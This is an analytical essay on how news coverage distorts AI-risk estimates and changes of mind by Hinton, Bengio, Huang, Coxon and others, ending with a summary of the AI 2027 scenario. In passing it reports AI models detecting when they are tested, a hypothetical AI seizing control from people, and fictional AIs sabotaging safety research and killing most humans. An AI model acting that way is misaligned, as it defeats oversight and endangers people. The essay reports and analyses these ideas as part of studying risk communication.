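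The disaster changed as well. Mattingly spoke of wiping out humanity, but Scribner wrote of societal collapse. The change may have begun with Klein, since Dina (2026) wrote of a 10% chance of "societal destruction" in *'Don't ship the product'*, which covered the same podcast for the technology site The Next Web. Many people can survive a societal collapse, so Scribner's readers could reasonably have thought that Huang was dismissing a much milder warning than Hinton had given.

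Huang objected mainly that the figure was unscientific: "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." Dina reports that he also called such talk irresponsible and cited Hinton's old advice to stop training radiologists as a failed forecast. "All of his predictions have been wrong," Huang said, as quoted in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026).

Hinton had made Huang's main point himself, on CNN, six weeks earlier. He had already called his 10–20% estimate a "wild guess" in a CBS interview in April 2025, according to Fortune, and three months after that interview he warned another audience that "these numbers are all just gut feelings", as Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* recorded. Both men agree that nobody has calculated the risk, so their dispute is about whether a guess is worth stating publicly.

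Hinton replied in an interview that the Guardian published on 13 October. As Constantin reports it, he said he wasn't predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk. If you heard that a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, he said, "you wouldn't get on the bus". In the 凤凰网 version, he also says, in Chinese translation, that a number is meant to show that the risk is serious, and that we don't know how serious. Its full headline still gives the probability of AI exterminating humanity as 10% to 20%, without his explanation of why the figure shouldn't be read that way.

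### What goes missing

A headline that reports a number from an interview can leave out which event the number refers to, the period it covers, any conditions attached, the speaker's doubts about the number, and whose opinions went into it. The table compares the details Hinton has given with his figures since the METR session.

| Occasion | Figure | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR session, June 2024 | 10–20%, or over 50% as his own impression | "Existential threat" | Not given |
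| BBC Radio 4, December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years |
| CBS, April 2025 | 10–20% | AI takes control from people | Not given |
| Interview with Nicholas Thompson, July 2025 | 20% | Catastrophic harm to humanity | 20 years |
| CNN, August 2026 | 10–20%, quoted by Mattingly | AI wipes out humanity | Not given |
| BBC Newsnight, September 2026 | Over 10% | Human extinction | 10 years |

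Some of this variety came from Hinton himself, who moved between extinction and losing control and often gave no time period. He may regard the differences as unimportant, since he thinks of his figures as gut feelings. To report the figures exactly, interviewers would have had to ask him which disaster he meant and by when, and they seldom did.

People also quote only one end of the range, whichever suits the occasion. Macao News wrote "as much as 20 percent", which makes the increase look as large as possible. Huang attacked "that 10 percent chance", the bottom of the range, which sounds smaller.

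Press reports have preserved Hinton's doubts better than one might expect. Scribner, Axios, Fortune and Digital Watch all included his warning that he was guessing, but they put it in the text rather than the headline, so people who only glanced at the articles missed it. A report could fit nearly everything into one sentence, such as "Hinton guesses, after allowing for colleagues who worry less, that there is a 10–20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years."

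Lists of p(doom) figures leave out much more. The term seems to have started in 2009 as shorthand in the comments on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. It reached newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, and reporters now use it to rank prominent thinkers. In September 2026 Axios listed Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%, Elon Musk's figure of about 20%, Dario Amodei's 10–25% and Hinton's 10–20%. Amodei's figure was for a "catastrophic outcome", which could include much besides extinction. LeCun said that any guess was a wild one, but then guessed that doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

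Longer quotations show how badly such numbers fit together. Three of the people quoted by If Anyone Builds It gave these:

- Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said about 20% when an interviewer asked for the probability that she herself would die from AI before 2100.
- Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" in 2011. He meant the chance of extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, and he thought nobody had a good estimate.
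- Emad Mostaque, the founder of the image-generation company Stability AI, gave 50% over "an undefined time period".

In April 2023 Paul Christiano, who invented the main method for training chatbots on human feedback, estimated a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of somebody building powerful AI, which he defined as AI good enough to make human labor obsolete. He put the chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future by then at 46%. His p(doom) is either 20% or 46%, depending on what counts as doom, and both figures are conditional on such AI being built. Six days later The Independent reported in a headline that the "ChatGPT creator" saw a 50% chance that AI ends in "doom". The headline left out the 20% estimate, the ten-year period and the condition that powerful AI is built.

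### Ten per cent by when

Leaving out the period a risk covers can make the risk look several times larger or smaller. Suppose the risk is *r* every year. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *r*, and the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The chance that the disaster happens within those years is therefore 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

A 10% chance over 30 years means that 0.9 = (1 − *r*)^30, so the yearly chance *r* is about 0.35%. A 10% chance over 10 years means that 0.9 = (1 − *r*)^10, so *r* is about 1.05%, three times as much. At that higher rate, the chance over 30 years would be 27%.

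This affects how we should read Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. Axios said that Hinton and other leading figures had echoed his position for years. They do share his fear, but on the calculation above, Hubinger's figure implies a risk of at least 1.05% a year, while the range Hinton gave the BBC in 2024, spread over 30 years, implies between 0.35% and 0.74%. A report that gave only the percentages and left out the time periods would make Hubinger look no more worried than Hinton, and possibly less.

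The same calculation makes Hinton's estimates harder to compare. According to 凤凰网, he told the BBC's Newsnight in September 2026 that the chance of extinction in the next ten years was above 10%, and that it was silly to put it at 1%. If the yearly risk is constant, that would be a marked increase from his earlier "10 to 20%", even though the figure looks about the same or a little lower. But he also said that his position had always been the same.

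He could be right about that, because the risk is probably not constant. Axios cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which judged that current systems weren't capable of making humanity lose control. If so, the risk is close to zero until much more capable AI arrives, and rises afterwards. Someone who expects such AI soon could think that most of the risk over the next 30 years falls in the first ten, which would make "above 10% in ten years" compatible with "10–20% in 30". The yearly figures are useful for comparing claims that cover different periods, but they don't show how dangerous any particular year will be.

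Leaving out the date of a forecast can also change the period it covers. The "next 30 years" in Hinton's 2024 BBC interview end in 2054, but if a journalist repeats the phrase in 2026 without its date, the period appears to end in 2056.

### If anyone builds it

Reports of Yudkowsky's view leave out its condition more often than any other part. In TIME in March 2023, he argued that if people build a superhumanly smart AI in anything like present circumstances, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to the training of large AI models so that nobody would build such an AI. The book he wrote with Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has the condition in its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's argument is about superintelligence made with something like today's techniques and understanding.

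Without its condition, Yudkowsky's claim becomes a flat prediction that everyone will die. JLW Newsletter says that the answers of people building AI range from "preposterously ridiculous" to "everyone will die", and the second phrase repeats the end of his claim but leaves out the condition. Lists of p(doom) similarly put him at over 95% without mentioning what has to happen first.

An estimate of the risk from superintelligence can depend heavily on whether it assumes that superintelligence will be built. For example, a leading pessimist might be 95% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, and think there is a 40% chance that governments will prevent anyone from building it. If it is otherwise certain to arrive, her overall estimate of catastrophe is 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%. If the great powers then sign a treaty and she raises the chance of prevention to 80%, her overall estimate falls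 to 19%. A newspaper might report that she had changed her mind about the danger, even though she thinks the technology is exactly as deadly as before.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a related complaint about p(doom) on the website for If Anyone Builds It. They write that giving one probability, instead of several that each assume a different response from society, "strikes us as defeatist". One person may give a high number because they think nobody can prevent the catastrophe, and another because they think people could prevent it but won't. If most experts mean that people won't prevent it, but the public hears that they can't, the public may give up on preventing an avoidable disaster. They also object to people in Silicon Valley trading their numbers "a bit like baseball cards". Both objections appear in a footnote to a page of p(doom) figures, so even people who dislike the convention find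 it hard to do without.

The shorter version, "Everyone will die", is close to what Yudkowsky fears, because he expects companies to build superintelligence unless somebody stops them. But it leaves out his remedy, which was his reason for writing the TIME article. It also makes his claim easier to refute than it should be. If governments halt the research and humanity survives, that will disprove the flat prediction but not his conditional one. Sceptics can fairly answer that the conditional claim is very hard to test, since the only conclusive experiment would be to build the superintelligence he wants to forbid.

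Experts misstate such claims too. In the METR session, Hinton put Yudkowsky's confidence at 99.999%. A note on If Anyone Builds It corrects him and adds that so many nines would be "an insane degree of confidence".

A news story and its headline can keep the qualifications attached to a warning. In September 2026 Hinton told the Atlantic how an AI might turn against people without anyone intending it. Ma (2026) reported this for Fortune in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. Hinton imagined an AI whose task was to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent one might decide that the best way was to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live better, but it might still take control from them, because that is how to get things done. Ma kept Hinton's "if it's so much smarter than us"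 in the text and his "may" in the headline, and gave no probability. The article is alarming, but readers can see what would have to go wrong.

### Whether to give a number at all

Huang has a good case against numbers like Hinton's. An insurer's estimate of the risk of a house fire rests on records of many fires, and a weather forecaster can check whether it rained on 30% of the days that had a 30% chance of rain. No such record exists for human extinction. A percentage still looks like the result of a calculation, particularly when it comes from a Nobel laureate, and reporters seem to treat it as one. After the BBC interview, they treated the difference between 10% and 10–20% as a trend, though a difference of that size may not mean anything if the figure is a gut feeling.

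His argument from Hinton's record is weaker. Telling hospitals to stop training radiologists was a serious mistake, and it is a reason to doubt Hinton's predictions of how soon machines will replace people. But one bad forecast doesn't make all of them wrong. Hinton told the Guardian that rogue AI agents had learned to communicate with each other, an idea people had once dismissed as science fiction. Constantin notes that the newspaper presented his remarks in the context of the attack on Hugging Face. Neither example is much evidence about extinction, which nobody can have a record of predicting correctly.

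Huang makes such judgements too. In July he told Axios (*Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, 2026) that the claim that AI is "going to be the end of humanity" was "complete nonsense". Hinton hasn't made that claim. Even his private figure leaves a substantial chance that people survive, and the one he usually gives makes survival much more likely than not. If "complete nonsense" means that the chance is about zero, it is also an estimate, and Huang has no more data for it than Hinton has for 10%.

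The press also simplifies Huang's views. In the Klein interview he said that if AI labs had no way to contain their experiments, "the answer is that we have to shut the labs down". He supported independent safety auditors, and said Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into checking its products, in contrast to labs that put 80% into making AI more capable. Dina led with this part of the conversation, while Scribner led with "Enough predictions". Readers of Scribner's article alone would learn that Huang rejects the forecasts, but not that he would shut down a lab over the kind of failure the forecasters fear.

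Hinton defends giving a number by arguing that words alone don't show how large a risk the speaker has in mind. Huang could agree that the dangers of AI are "serious" and mean lawsuits over faulty products, but a 10% chance of extinction can't be read that way. The argument doesn't need an exact figure. Hinton told CBS that the probability of AI taking over was "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%", and most people would refuse to board a bus with even a 1% chance of crashing. If Anyone Builds It similarly argues that a 5% chance of killing everyone would more than justify shutting down the whole field.

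The bus comparison is imperfect because a passenger who waits for the next bus loses very little, whereas giving up advanced AI would mean giving up medical treatments that Hinton himself expects to be immensely valuable. His own advice is also milder than the comparison suggests. According to Ma, he said in the Atlantic interview that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel and not like its brakes, advice that assumes AI development will continue.

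A speaker can also show how they reached a number. In 2023, Bengio told ABC News in Australia that the chance of catastrophe was about 20%, and he gave some of the estimates behind that figure. He saw a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level ability within a decade, and a better than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying these gives a little over 25%, so something else must have lowered the total. The estimates are also guesses, but they are easier to dispute than the total. A critic who thinks human-level AI is 30 years away can lower the first estimate and recalculate.

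Hinton has never published such a breakdown, and has said that the evidence for one doesn't exist. His figure shows that he disagrees with Huang and LeCun about whether the danger deserves attention. Several of the stories also used it to show whether he had become more or less worried between interviews, but it is much too rough for that.

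## How a change of mind about danger is reported

Percentages aren't the only sign journalists use to show that somebody has changed their mind about AI. They also use resignations, regrets and hopeful remarks. A story about a changed view may be reporting:

- a new estimate of how dangerous AI is, or of how soon it will be dangerous
- a new willingness to say publicly what the person already thought
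- a new job, or the end of an old one
- an answer to a different question from the one the person answered before
- new wording by a reporter or editor, when the person thinks what they thought all along

Several of these can happen at once, but readers learn different things from each. If an expert changes her estimate because of new evidence, other people have a reason to look at that evidence too. If she has held the same opinion for years and only now said so, readers learn what she thinks, but nothing recent convinced her.

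### Hinton leaves Google

On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that Hinton had quit Google to speak freely about the risks of AI. The same day, Hinton wrote on Twitter that the article wrongly implied he had left to criticize Google. He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google". DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) included this correction and his view that the company had "acted very responsibly".

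The Times had some grounds for the implication. It reported that Hinton had not wanted to criticize Google or other companies in public until he had quit, and that he thought Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the year before. But readers may assume that a man who leaves to criticize his employer knows of something wrong there, whereas Hinton was worried about where the whole field was heading. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* was more accurate when it wrote that he wanted to "more freely criticize the industry".

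Hinton gave fuller reasons for leaving Google, which he called "complicated", to Lazarus (2023) in *The godfather of AI*, a Spectator interview that began ten minutes after the Times announced his departure. It was partly an ordinary retirement, since he was 75 and finding the technical work harder because it meant remembering so many fine details. He also wanted to praise Google, and thought people would believe him more readily if he no longer worked there. He thought that anyone who works for an organization censors themselves, even if nobody tells them to.

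Hinton had already spoken about the danger in a CBS interview in late March, when he said it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. In the same interview, he said that he used to expect general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take "20 years or less", according to the University of Toronto's *CBS News travels to Toronto to explore the future of AI*. Popular Science reports that he also told Google in March that he was leaving, so he may already have decided to go when he spoke to CBS.

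His technical beliefs had changed too. He told Lazarus that for 49 of the 50 years he had worked on neural networks, he believed brains were better than anything he was building. Then Google's language model PaLM shocked him by explaining why a joke was funny. He also began to think that digital minds had an advantage over biological ones. Sara Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, reported his explanation at a conference two days after the Times story. Many copies of a model can run on different machines, and when one copy learns something, all the others know it, whereas a person who has learned quantum mechanics has to teach it to the next person slowly. The models also had far fewer connections than a human brain, yet in Hinton's view they knew about a thousand times as much as any one human, so he thought they might have a better way of learning.

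He told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people, a remark that Fortune (2023) reprinted. He plainly had a new estimate on that question. Extinction is a less clear case, because he told Lazarus that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat", so he had no earlier estimate to revise.

Later accounts have made Hinton's position look more definite than it was. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, wrote that Hinton gave the Times odds of 10% to 20% when he left. But on the day the story appeared, Hinton told Lazarus, "I don't want to give a number." When Lazarus pressed him, he said that if you have two alternatives and very little understanding of what is going on, you should say 50%, which was a way of saying that he didn't know. This answer may be the origin of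 the claim that he started at 50% and later became more hopeful, so that claim has more basis than it first appears to.

Hinton also remembered his old forecast differently at different times. In March he recalled it as 20 to 50 years, and in the Times as "30 to 50 years or even longer". The Times figure makes his change of mind look bigger.

The Times also reported that "a part of him" now regretted his life's work. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023), published in Fortune the same day, had a headline that left out the words "a part of him". The headline also joined two separate remarks with a "because", making the difficulty of stopping "bad actors" the reason for his regret. A BBC story at the end of the month, which RTC89FM reprinted, said simply that he regretted his work. In October, the University of Toronto's *Humanity is at a ‘turning point’ with AI* reported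 that he had told CBS's *60 Minutes* he had no regrets.

| Date in 2023 | Source | Hinton's feelings about his work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | New York Times | "A part of him" regrets it |
| 1 May | Prakash's headline | He regrets it |
| 1 May | Interview with Lazarus | "I don't really have regrets" |
| 31 May | BBC | He regretted it |
| October | University of Toronto | No regrets |

Hinton had the mixed feelings one might expect about his past work, and there is little sign that they changed during the year. Somebody who read only the May headlines and the October story would think he had made peace with his past over the summer, but he denied having real regrets on the day the story broke in May. He gave the Times and Lazarus almost the same excuse, that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. He also told Lazarus that the decision to work on AI was wise at the time, though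 it may have turned out to be "unfortunate".

### Bengio's alarm and his optimism

On 31 May 2023 the BBC reported in a headline that Yoshua Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay on his website, Bengio wrote that he had never said this to the BBC or anyone else. According to the essay, he had said that the situation was "challenging, emotionally speaking" for people who had built their careers on the idea that their work was good for humanity.

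The BBC's text, which News Sniffer archived, includes that remark, followed by a second quotation, "You could say I feel lost." Without a recording, no one can know whether he said this. Both sides may be nearly right, because the phrase "life's work" appears in the reporter's paraphrase, not in the quotation about feeling lost, and the headline combined the two. Pringle (2023), in *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets*, went further in Fortune that day by reporting regrets, which neither quotation mentions.

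Bengio explains in his essay what had really changed. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which warns about losing control of superhuman AI, and had understood the argument. But he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, so he carried on with his research. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it used language. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, probably without any new principle in its design. He shortened his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

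He had revised his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive, and the earlier date made an old argument urgent. He describes the change as gradual, over the winter and spring of 2023, and as partly emotional, because he kept thinking about his 20-month-old grandchild. The word "lost" conveys some of that emotion but leaves out his reasoning.

In a Fortune headline in January 2026, Bengio said he had found a fix for AI's biggest risks and had become more optimistic about humanity's future by "a big margin". Goldman (2026) interviewed him for the article, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, on the day that LawZero, his non-profit research organization, announced its board.

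"By a big margin" was Bengio's own phrase, but "found a fix" overstated his claim. In the interview he used "fix" only to say that he had once "had no notion of how we could fix the problem". He was now "very confident" that people could build AI systems without hidden goals, and increasingly confident that this could happen in a "reasonable number of years". His proposed system, which he calls Scientist AI, would make honest predictions about the world and have no aims of its own. It could check the behavior of AI agents, which do pursue aims. His team was still researching how to build it.

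Goldman's article included the main qualifications. Bengio did not think a technical solution would be enough, because people could misuse even a safe system as "a tool of domination". He said that AI agents had been improving exponentially and that companies were under "irresistible" pressure to build more of them. He admitted that few other researchers who worry about catastrophe shared his optimism.

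A researcher can become more confident that safe AI can be built and still expect nearly as much danger from the AI that companies are building. Suppose she thinks that AI built in the usual way has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a safe design would have none. She first puts the chance that the safe design will be ready in time at 10%, and later raises it to 60%. If she is sure that companies will use it, her overall estimate of catastrophe falls from 45% to 20%. If she thinks there is only a 20% chance that they will, it falls from 49% to 44%. In both cases she could truthfully say that she had become much more optimistic about a technical solution.

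Bengio seems closer to the second case. He told Goldman that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good. Goldman adds that most frontier labs are heading in a very different direction from Scientist AI, and critics say Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. Readers could easily have thought from the Fortune headline that the danger was nearly over.

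Bengio's later warnings are compatible with the January interview because they address different questions. At the launch of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which he chairs, he said that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", as quoted in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. In April, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*, asked him about a model that had found thousands of unknown security flaws and that only companies chosen by Anthropic could use. Bengio objected to private individuals "deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else" and called for a regulator and an agreement with China. In October he publicly urged safety-minded researchers to leave the frontier labs. He can give these warnings and still believe that a safe system is possible, and thinking he has a safer method gives him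 an extra reason to object when companies ignore it.

One of Bengio's apparent changes of mind came from the new date on a republished article. On 1 October 2025 Fortune published *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), based on an interview Bengio had given to the Wall Street Journal. The story appeared again on Fortune's site with the same headline and the date 12 May 2026. The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* then reported that Bengio had "renewed his warning", though its next sentence explained that the interview came from the previous October. Anyone following the headlines would have seen him hopeful in January and warning of extinction again in May, but he had given the gloomier interview more than three months before the hopeful one.

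### Huang's zero

The Next Web compared two of Jensen Huang's public appearances and reported that he had moved in the other direction (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). At the All-In Summit, a technology conference, President Trump telephoned him on stage and called fear of AI a hoax. Huang didn't use that word, but he said that apocalyptic predictions were not grounded in science, and that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. On 18 September CBS released part of an interview in which he said there was a 0% chance that AI would end the world by 2030. He also said that the industry should go as fast as it can, whatever anyone else does.

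The advice about pacing is compatible with Huang's zero. The advice is about what a company should do if it loses control of its work, while the zero is about whether the world will end within four years. A company that has lost control could do great damage without ending the world, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Huang's zero contradicts the most alarming reading of Coxon's warning, which was about the end of the decade, but it doesn't extend to the 30 years that Hinton had mentioned to the BBC.

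The two pieces of advice are harder to reconcile. Dina called going as fast as possible "the opposite" of pacing. But Huang also told CBS that the industry would never ship products before they were ready, so he may have meant that companies should hurry as long as they are in control. That would make the two remarks consistent, though "irrespective of anyone else" still sounds more reckless than what he said at the summit.

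His account of the evidence did shift. Someone who says a forecast is not grounded in science means that nobody knows enough to make it, so they can't also know that the chance is exactly zero. Dina noticed the difference between these two claims and made it a large part of the story.

Even so, Huang probably did not harden his position between August and September. He had already told Axios in July that the end of humanity was "complete nonsense", and in the Klein interview, also in September, he said that labs unable to contain their experiments would have to shut down. He seems to have believed throughout that AI won't end the world and that a lab out of control should stop, and to have stressed whichever view fitted the question. Dina rightly warned readers in the text that CBS had released only an excerpt and that the full interview would air that Sunday, but the headline presented the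 shift as a fact.

### Leaving as news

The press reported Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic mainly as news of a departure. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, mostly at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes his charge that "neither company is acting responsibly". He wrote that staff at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first".

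The resignation certainly showed a new willingness to speak, but it isn't clear how far his own opinion had changed. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his breaking point was the combination of models becoming harder to monitor and companies being under pressure to win. Models that detect when somebody is testing them used to be science fiction, he said, and were now "just a daily fact". This may describe a new estimate of the danger, but he gave no earlier one to compare it with.

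Coxon claimed that other insiders had not changed their minds. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and admit their fear in private. If he is right, some future stories about insiders becoming alarmed will be about people who were already alarmed and have begun to say so publicly. Outsiders cannot check private conversations, but Evan Hubinger backed his account of what people at Anthropic believe, and Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

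Some labels in the coverage gave a misleading impression of the departure. The Axios *Scoop* called Coxon a whistleblower in its headline, which suggests he had exposed hidden misconduct. But he told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he worried that the race would make it cut corners in future. Gizmodo noted that he had acknowledged revealing no secrets about what industry leaders believe, and described his message as "not-at-all breaking news".

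Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, called Coxon a safety researcher, although the article says that he had led work on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, so he was helping to make AI more capable. That arguably makes his warning more striking, since safety researchers are expected to worry. The date in the headline is also wrong. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, while 2036 fits Hubinger's estimate for the next ten years. The Associated Press report that appeared as PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) called Coxon simply a researcher and said that his concerns echoed those of others inside and outside the industry.

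Lichtenberg counted at least four earlier departures or mass statements of this kind since 2023 and compared the attention that some of them received. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", and his post reached about a million views in 48 hours. Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg called Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, which overstates the similarity. In the line he quoted, Leike complained that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and a complaint about one company's priorities is much narrower than a warning about human extinction.

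Lichtenberg was more careful about what the view counts mean. He drew on Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's account of an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more people repeat it. Cascades can spread true claims as well as false ones. The size of Coxon's audience therefore doesn't make his warning more credible than Sharma's.

Exit stories also give a one-sided sample of changes of mind. A researcher who grows more worried can resign and post a warning, while one who grows less worried will probably keep working and get no coverage. Worried researchers who stay also tend to go unreported. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, gave a numerical estimate of the risk, and said that the company had no plan for solving alignment for superintelligence. His statement was more specific than Coxon's in several ways, but most outlets reported it as a reaction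 to the resignation. Without the resignation, it would probably have received much less coverage.

### The sceptic who stays the same

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not change his mind about AI's dangers after ChatGPT's release. In the article about Bengio, Goldman gives LeCun one sentence, reporting that he does not think today's systems pose catastrophic risks. The BBC's 2023 story mentioned him as the third "godfather", after the two who had voiced concern. Reporters can't easily write a story about an unchanged opinion, so LeCun tends to appear as a contrast in stories about other people.

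Coverage organized around changes of mind can make opinion seem to be moving faster than it is. Two of the three prizewinners became alarmed in the spring of 2023, and each made news by doing so. The third, LeCun, considered the same technology and kept his view. That also tells readers something about how convincing the evidence was, though it doesn't prove him right, since people can keep a view out of stubbornness. Bengio argues in his essay that researchers find it painful to think their work may be harmful and are tempted to dismiss the idea. That could apply to LeCun, but Bengio also warned that people with strong positions on either side, himself included, should examine their own biases.

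Steady opinions sometimes become news, usually when readers might expect them to have changed. Slashdot's *A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction* summarized Bengio's Wall Street Journal interview in October 2025, two years after he had called for a pause that never came. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduced interviews with Hinton, Bengio and others about why they were still worried. The interviews were part of a set of MIT Technology Review articles on correcting hype about AI. In both cases, the people whose views hadn't changed were warning about AI. For the same reason, a headline such as "LeCun still unconvinced" would make sense after a frightening incident.

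### Whether converts persuade people

Editors may be right that a convert makes a better story. Researchers have tested, on subjects other than AI, whether converts also change more minds. In a 1973 experiment by the psychologist Donald Dutton, audiences trusted speakers more, and changed their own opinions more, when the speakers had abandoned their organization's position than when they repeated it. Levine and Valle found in 1975 that people rated a reformed alcoholic more favorably as a speaker against drinking than a lifelong teetotaller. The usual explanation is that a person who changes sides has something to lose by it, and so must be sincere.

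Lyons, Hasell and colleagues (2019), in *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, tested this explanation with a real convert. Mark Lynas, a British environmental writer, had campaigned against genetically modified (GM) crops before changing sides, and he explained the change in a 2013 speech to farmers. In the spring of 2017, they showed 727 American adults one of three clips from the speech. In the first, Lynas simply argued for GM crops. In the second, he described his old beliefs as myths and replaced them with his new ones. The third added his reasons for changing, including that he had realized he accepted the science on climate change while rejecting it on GM crops.

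Participants then answered questions about GM food and rated the speaker and his arguments. The table compares the two conversion clips with the plain one. The ratings come from the 597 people in the main analysis.

| Clip | Length | Viewers who said Lynas had changed his mind | Rating of his arguments (7-point scale) | Rating of his credibility (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument only | 1:30 | 54% | Baseline | Baseline |
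| Change of mind | 1:23 | 92% | +0.28 | +0.02 |
| Change of mind with reasons | 3:15 | 91% | +0.28 | +0.13 |

Neither difference in credibility was statistically significant, so viewers did not clearly trust Lynas more for having changed sides. They did find his arguments stronger when he said he had changed sides, although all three clips made the same four points in favor of GM crops. Lyons and colleagues suggest that hearing someone state a view and then refute it makes people pay closer attention to the argument. Adding his reasons for changing sides made no difference.

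The effect on attitudes was small. The researchers estimated that people's stronger impression of the arguments moved their attitudes to GM food by 0.15, about a fifth of the scale's standard deviation of 0.75. That is the effect by one route, and adding up all the routes in the main model gives a total difference of about 0.08 for the short conversion clip and 0.13 for the long one. The paper doesn't report whether those totals could be due to chance. The Annenberg Public Policy Center was less cautious in its press release, *Can a Critic Who Becomes a Believer Sway Others?*, where it reported that the conversion story "had a greater impact on the attitudes" of viewers than direct advocacy.

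The order of the questions weakens the explanation too. Participants gave their opinions about GM food before they rated the arguments, so some may have rated the arguments highly because they already liked GM food. More than half of those who saw the plain clip also thought Lynas had changed his mind, which may have hidden part of the real effect. And since every participant saw Lynas arguing for GM crops, the experiment can't show how persuasive any of the clips was compared with seeing no clip.

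This may not apply to AI. Lynas gave up his alarm and moved towards the scientific consensus that GM food is as safe as other food, whereas Hinton and Bengio became alarmed about a question that divides experts. Lyons and colleagues warned that a conversion in the other direction might work differently. Their participants also had weak opinions, and only 8% said they knew a lot about GM crops. By September 2026, though, many Americans had strong feelings about AI companies, or at least about data centers.

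The experiment also compared two versions of the same man. To learn whether Hinton persuades people better than a steady critic would, or whether LeCun loses influence by never changing his mind, researchers would have to compare different speakers, as Levine and Valle did with the alcoholic and the teetotaller. They would also have to use news stories, because Lynas spoke for himself, on video, for at least 80 seconds, and even the shortest clip contained his arguments. Bengio's essay is the nearest equivalent in this debate, because it sets out what he used to believe and explains why he gave it up. A headline about a godfather's regrets includes the conversion but leaves out the arguments, which seemed to matter most in the Lynas experiment.

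## How a revised AI timeline is reported

News reports can overstate how far a forecaster's AI timeline has moved. In January 2026, several outlets reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher behind the *AI 2027* scenario, had moved his forecast for superintelligence from 2027 to 2034. He had lengthened his forecasts since the scenario came out nine months earlier, but his median date for AGI, the date by which he thought it as likely as not to have arrived, had moved by only about two and a half years. Much of the rest of the reported seven-year gap came from comparing different kinds of forecast.

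### What the scenario claimed

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the next few years through a fictional company called OpenBrain. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo and his colleagues tried to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible", although this meant depicting one future out of many.

Eli Lifland, one of the authors, summarized the plot in an episode of the podcast AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. AI agents improve through 2025 and 2026, mainly at writing software. In 2027 they come close to automating all coding, and China steals the leading American model. AI then speeds up AI research, which produces better AI that speeds up the research further. This loop, known as an intelligence explosion, leads from automated coding to superintelligence within about a year. Staff at OpenBrain notice signs that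 the AIs are sabotaging safety research, and somebody leaks a memo to the New York Times. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down.

The scenario has two endings. In one, the race continues, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down, switches to a safer way of building AI, and humanity survives.

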